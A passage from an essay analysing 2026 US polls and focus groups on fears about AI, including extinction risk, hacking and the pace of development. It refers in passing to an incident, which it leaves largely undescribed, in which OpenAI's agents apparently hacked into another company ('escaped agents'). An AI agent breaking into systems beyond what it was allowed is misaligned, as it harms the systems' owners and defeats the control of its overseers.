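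|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Whether AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
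| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| ABC/*Washington Post*/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Which consequences of AI are a high risk | 73% hacking of secure systems, 65% loss of many jobs, 33% human extinction |

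AP-NORC's 64 per cent can't be soundly compared with the earlier YouGov or Fox News figures, because the pollsters worded the question differently and found their respondents in different ways. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, while people volunteer for YouGov's. YouGov's figure was 71 per cent in May, which would suggest that concern then fell by seven points. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of voters in a January Fox News poll thought AI was moving too quickly, which would suggest a rise of five points.

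Even identical percentages may be unrelated. In June, CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reported that 73 per cent were worried about the increased use of AI. That was also the share who distrusted AI on ethics in July, feared for human survival in September and saw a high risk of hacking in October. Reuters/Ipsos also found in September that 73 per cent thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that 73 per cent prioritised safe development over staying ahead of other countries.

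By the autumn, a third of Americans, or slightly more, seem to have taken the danger of extinction from AI very seriously. Ipsos's figure was 33 per cent, and 37 per cent told Public First that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is consistent with these figures because it includes everyone who was "somewhat" concerned. In that poll, 38 per cent were very concerned. Roser reads the 73 per cent as the share who believe that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That goes a little beyond the question, because people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely.

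Hacking ranked first among the risks in the ABC poll, with majorities in both parties. The incident may have contributed to this, since it involved hacking by OpenAI's agents. But people have known about computer crime for decades, and the poll's wording, "AI hacking secure computer systems", also covers criminals who use AI as a tool. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so by themselves.

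### Averages can hide opposite changes

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September, found that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned that AI could end humanity, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Among conservatives the share was 44 per cent, almost unchanged from 45. An event that frightened both groups equally would not produce this difference. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have reassured some of his supporters and alarmed some of his opponents.

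Rutgers found that Republicans had overtaken Democrats in their confidence that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that it would. By the summer of 2026, it was 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans. The national figure had barely moved from 46 per cent, so it did not show these opposite shifts. Amplification and discounting could cancel out in the same way after an incident, but the Rutgers survey finished too soon after the announcement to test this.

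### What happened when people heard the story

A set of focus groups gives more direct evidence about the incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious doesn't name its client, but the client probably wanted AI regulation, because Engagious' advice is about how to win support for it.

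In the July sessions, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. It reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people who might have dismissed the danger as scaremongering now found it plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident before, and many were horrified.

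This would be expected if people discount warnings from executives who might profit from them. A break-in at another company is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, at least for people who haven't heard anyone call it one. Engagious's account of the incident left out the publicity theory that Thickstun and others had been promoting since July. The test therefore measured reactions to a clear and sympathetic version of the story, not to the argument people would have seen in the news.

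There are other reasons for caution. Engagious gives no figures for the size of the groups or the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between July and August, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with a more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. People in the July groups already supported all six proposed regulations, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so their support did not depend on the incident.

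The August participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious calls the incident a case of "science fiction becoming science reality". But it acknowledges that the August script contained references to science fiction and Hollywood, so nobody can tell how many people would have thought of the films unprompted. The films evidently did not make these participants laugh the incident off.

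Few focus group participants knew about the incident three or four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, which may be the most useful finding for interpreting the national polls. A few focus groups can't represent the country. But if most Americans were equally unaware in mid-August, the incident could not yet have directly changed many opinions, however persuasive it was to people who heard the details.

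### Too many causes at once

By September people had other reasons to worry about AI. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, saying that AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. The heads of several AI companies then called for slower development, and 69 per cent of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and Trump rejected it.

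The campaign for the 3 November midterm elections was also under way. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the October poll, describes AI and data centres as major issues in Ohio's race for governor and in Senate races in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's policy. In Quinnipiac's March poll, opponents of a local data centre most often cited electricity costs and water use, which are unrelated to escaped agents.

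YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken on 18–21 September, just after the resignation and the calls for a slowdown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents the British results as following that week's warnings. If concern rose in both countries, American politics can't be the whole explanation, because Britain had no midterm campaign. The warnings and the incident both remain possible causes, and they may not be separate, because an executive who had just seen agents break into another company would have had a stronger reason to call for a slowdown.

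Later polls have the same problem and some new ones. *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a November Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 56 per cent of registered voters disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. In September, AP-NORC had found 67 per cent disapproval among all adults. The lower figure isn't evidence that the public had calmed down, because the two polls sampled different groups and 18 per cent of the November voters neither approved nor disapproved.

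Isolating the influence of fiction is even harder because almost all American adults are familiar with the films, so the remaining evidence is anecdotal. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press for its report on the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. But he worried most about losing his job, and could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night.
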